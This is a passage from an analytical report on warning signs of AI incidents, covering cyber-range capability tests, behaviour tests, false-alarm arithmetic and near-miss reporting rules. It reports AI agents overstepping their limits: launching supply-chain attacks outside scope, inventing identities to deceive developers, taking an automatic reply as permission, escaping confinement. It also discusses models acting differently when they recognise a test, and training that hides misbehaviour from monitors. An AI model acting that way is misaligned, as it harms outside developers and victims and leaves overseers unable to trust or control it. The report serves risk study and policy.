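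These results are mainly a warning about intrusions run by people, since an attacker with the same model could aim it at a real company. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so the risk depends largely on how soon an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for those released in early and mid-2025. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September, so if that gap holds, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early January and early April 2027. That would give defenders one to four months from 1 December, when AISI published the Zero Energy results. AISI itself expects only that comparable ability may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

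The Last Ones range gives a rough check on this estimate. Mythos Preview finished it five months before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which Britain's NCSC dates from September. This is only one case, and the free release of ARTEX in July may explain the timing just as well.

Zero Energy exaggerates the danger in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

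- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no security staff or defensive AI responding to the attack.
- One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer servers.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Attackers could also do better than AISI did by spending more money or having a person steer the model. The result is therefore more worrying for a hospital with nobody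 watching its network at night than for a large bank.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

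Even the faster estimate, one doubling every 4.7 months, was soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. At the estimated rate, going from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the collection, would take about 26 months. But about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

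Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the human times are experts' guesses. A larger problem is that a test can't measure how capable a model is once the model solves every task. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress was still faster than predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The forecasts therefore underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, while the tests overstated how easily AI could attack a defended network.

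AISI's tests of the skills needed for self-replication are an early warning sign for worms and for agents that copy themselves to escape control. Success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. A model that succeeds at 60% of separate steps would still complete a chain of four only 13% of the time. Nobody had confirmed an AI worm outside a laboratory by October 2026, so the tests have given about a year's warning so far. But a test of the model alone could easily miss the danger, because the Toronto researchers built a worm from a small model by adding software around it.

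Capability tests are a poorer guide to biological misuse. Models beat leading virologists on a written troubleshooting test, yet novices who used models did no better at the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. Capability tests may even mislead people about the risk of mistaken decisions, because a better score encourages them to check the model's answers less.

### Tests of behaviour

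A model that can attack outsiders may never do so, so AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would. It gave Astra a security test with a limited scope, inside a simulation that included outside software projects and their developers. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside its scope, planting malicious code in software that others use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

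AISI's test results for OpenAI's model are the most direct warning available of agents acting outside their task, but they came late. AISI tested the model before release but published the results in late September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. If OpenAI had such a result earlier, it could act on it, but its customers could not.

The main weakness is that a model may realise it is in a test. Suppose it realises this in a share w of runs, attacks at rate a in those runs, and attacks at rate b in the others. Then

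observed rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

The rate that matters outside the laboratory is b, the attack rate when the model does not recognise the simulation. Researchers observe only the total attack rate, and have to use clues in the model's reasoning to guess w (the share of runs in which it recognises the simulation) and a (its attack rate in those runs). Astra's observed total of 29.2% fits very different values of b. Suppose Astra recognised the simulation in half of its runs. If it behaved well in those runs and attacked in only 10% of them, b would be about 48%. If it treated the simulation as a game in which nobody could get hurt, and attacked in 50% of them, b would be about 8%.

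A model that behaves well only when it thinks the stakes are real can also hurt people if it mistakes a real situation for a test. In AISI's July tests, an agent running on Mythos 5 reasoned that GitHub, a site where developers share code, was "genuinely real". It then apparently decided that the real developers there were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

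OpenAI's own tests seem to contradict AISI's. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports these counts and adds that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and access keys.

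Both results can be right, because OpenAI simulated ordinary office work while AISI tested a situation that offered obvious opportunities to attack. A model can misbehave less often in ordinary work and still be much more dangerous when it has such opportunities. AISI's result deserves more weight in predicting the first serious incident, since a catastrophe would probably begin in an unusual situation. OpenAI's test is better evidence about the number of small incidents.

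It is slightly encouraging that, in AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. A company could prevent some of these attacks by having a person answer, or by making the automatic answer "no".

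Behaviour tests are weakest against failures nobody has thought of. AISI used and values information from earlier incidents, but says that spotting new kinds of failure is an urgent, unsolved problem. In December 2025 it reported that no model it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, and seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

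### Signs from real events

Signs from the real world don't depend on a convincing simulation, but somebody has to notice them and tell others.

Growth in the number of AI attack tools is an early warning sign of intrusions. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said in late November that the number freely available online had nearly doubled since October. One tool, ARTEX, appeared in July and attackers were using it by August, so a new tool may give about a month's notice. The Hacker News points out that the Swiss figure counts tools rather than attacks or victims. Ten bad copies of a tool would raise the count more than one excellent new tool, even though the new tool would be more dangerous.

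The time from patch to exploit is a warning sign for both intrusions and worms. For the PHP2Shell flaws, it was at most five days. If organisations install patches at a steady rate and take 30 days on average, 85% of them are still exposed after five days. If they take two days on average, only 8% are. Haigh now advises fixing flaws within hours. The measure makes the typical flaw look more dangerous than it is, because attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. It also gives no warning of zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists.

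Slow detection is a warning sign because agents acting outside their task, or human intruders, could do a lot before anyone stops them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia that an agent had broken into a government health portal.

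Delays like these also make the count of incidents too low. If cases doubled every three months and each took 84 days to become public, the public total would stay at about half the true total.

Near misses and minor incidents are the most informative of these signs when investigators publish the details. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before agents did both in the Hugging Face attack. But the number of incidents is hard to interpret. The Mitiga executive writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, while his own tally is over 80. The count would also rise if companies became more honest, even if their agents behaved no differently.

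### False alarms

A sign can appear before most serious incidents and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose 5% of quarters come just before a serious incident. (This is close to the 5.6% that follows from the invented rate of 0.23 catastrophes a year.) Suppose also that a sign appears before 80% of incidents and in 10% of quiet quarters. In 1,000 quarters there are 50 that precede an incident, and the sign appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 95 of the 950 quiet ones. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

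40 / (40 + 95) = 30%

Ignoring alarms could be a bad mistake even if seven out of ten come to nothing. Suppose extra precautions cost $50 million a quarter and halve the chance of a billion-dollar loss. If that chance averages 5% across all quarters, running the precautions all the time saves an average of $25 million a quarter, which is less than they cost. After an alarm, the chance is about 30%, so the precautions save about $150 million on average, three times their cost.

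If two equally reliable, independent signs both appear, the chance of an incident rises to 77%. But most of the signs aren't independent. A more capable AI model would do better on cyber ranges, shorten the time from patch to exploit and improve the attack tools, all at once. Counting these as three separate warnings would make people far too confident that an incident is coming.

Capability tests also can't identify which quarters are dangerous, because once a model has solved Zero Energy, the sign is present in every later quarter. They are better used to raise the estimate of how often incidents happen. Suppose a different sign appears in 80% of the quarters that precede an incident and 10% of those that don't. If the share of quarters that precede an incident rises from 5% to 15%, an alarm from that sign is right 59% of the time instead of 30%.

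Nobody knows the real percentages for any of the signs. If one quarter in 20 has an incident, it would take about 50 years to see ten incidents, and AI will be very different by then.

### Small incidents and large ones

Small incidents are far more common than large ones, so it would help if they predicted large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. On Heinrich's ratio, 80 unauthorised actions by AI agents, counted as accidents without injury, would correspond to about a quarter of one major accident.

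There is little reason to trust Heinrich's ratio. Fred Manuele, an American safety specialist, pointed out that nobody can check it because Heinrich's original records are not available. He also argued that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. For example, preventing slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion like the one that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its dangerous processes were under control.

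The same objection applies to AI. The invented rates used to compare the pathways imply about 67 disruptions per catastrophe for agents, 40 for intrusions and only about three for worms, and they assume that every successful biological attack is a catastrophe. If these rates are roughly right, small incidents can give useful warning about agents and intrusions. But a long quiet period is much less reassuring about worms or biological weapons, and incidents such as a lawyer submitting fake court citations are not evidence about the risk of either.

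Small incidents are better evidence about the risk of a large one when they share its cause. To judge this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the chance that a reactor fault would have damaged the core, given the safeguards that were still working. An AI regulator could do something similar. If 79 minor incidents each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe and an 80th had a 1 in 100 chance, the 80th would account for more than half of the total risk. The estimates would be much rougher than for reactors, which engineers understand far better, but still more useful than a raw count of incidents.

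### Who has to report near misses

A regulator can analyse near misses only if it hears about them, and AI companies rarely have to report them. The main reporting duties in Europe and California apply only after harm occurs, except for California's narrow rule about models that deceive their developers. Europe's reporting duty, Article 73 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Older industries have stronger rules on near misses. International aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and the Basel II rules for banks treat data on them as part of managing risk, as Gomez and colleagues describe.

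On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the NSA published guidance on rogue agents. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also introduces two definitions. A control incident occurs when agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator has imposed. A control near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

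Neither definition requires harm, which is an improvement on the state laws. The agents' takeover of the German wiki would probably count as a control incident, though it hurt nobody. The scripts that would have copied outgoing email never ran, so they look like a near miss.

The practices respond quite closely to what went wrong in July. Under them, operators should expect agents to find flaws in their confinement, and should place decoys that reveal when an agent has escaped. Operators should also shut down misbehaving agents automatically and restart them only after checking that the improved controls would have caught the incident. Investigators should cross-check findings with models from a different family. METR and Redwood's investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read records of an attack in which Sol took part.

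The guidance also warns developers not to retrain a model in a way that makes its misbehaviour harder to detect. This may be the most important precaution for anyone who relies on warning signs. If training penalises an agent whenever monitoring software catches it misbehaving, it may favour agents whose misbehaviour the software misses. Reported incidents would then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

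### The remaining gaps

Companies don't have to follow the incident practices issued by NIST, the NSA and CISA. After meeting their legal duties, they can choose whether to tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. A Senate bill would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, but it would not cover companies that don't supply the Pentagon.

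The definition of a control incident also leaves out hijacked agents, because the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a weakness that someone deliberately hid in the model. That makes sense for studying why agents misbehave on their own, but the victim of a break-in usually can't tell whether the agent was hijacked or acting on its own. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't tell in July.

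Victims generally get little help. The Mitiga executive writes that none of the outside organisations affected between July and October was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not written for them. He also complains that its list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but he is right that a victim's own access records are valuable evidence, because records are harder for an agent to alter when it can't reach them.

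Record-keeping could be a problem in Europe too. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack on an agent. They also found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents.

NIST plans to fill some of these gaps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that it will update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a part on AI misuse and malfunction, and set up a group in which organisations can exchange lessons. There is clearly demand for this. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations to rank ways to improve AI security, and better sharing of information and incidents came second in importance.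 (Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.)

The hardest gap to close is in the reporting of near misses, because a company that reports them gives opponents material for a lawsuit and looks more dangerous than one that hides them. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review already advise companies to consider running their investigations under a lawyer's direction, which can help keep the findings confidential. Aviation's no-blame rule reduces the fear of reporting, but applying it to every AI incident would weaken the liability that might make companies more careful. A reasonable compromise would be to protect honest, prompt reports of events that hurt nobody, and keep full liability for harm and for concealment.
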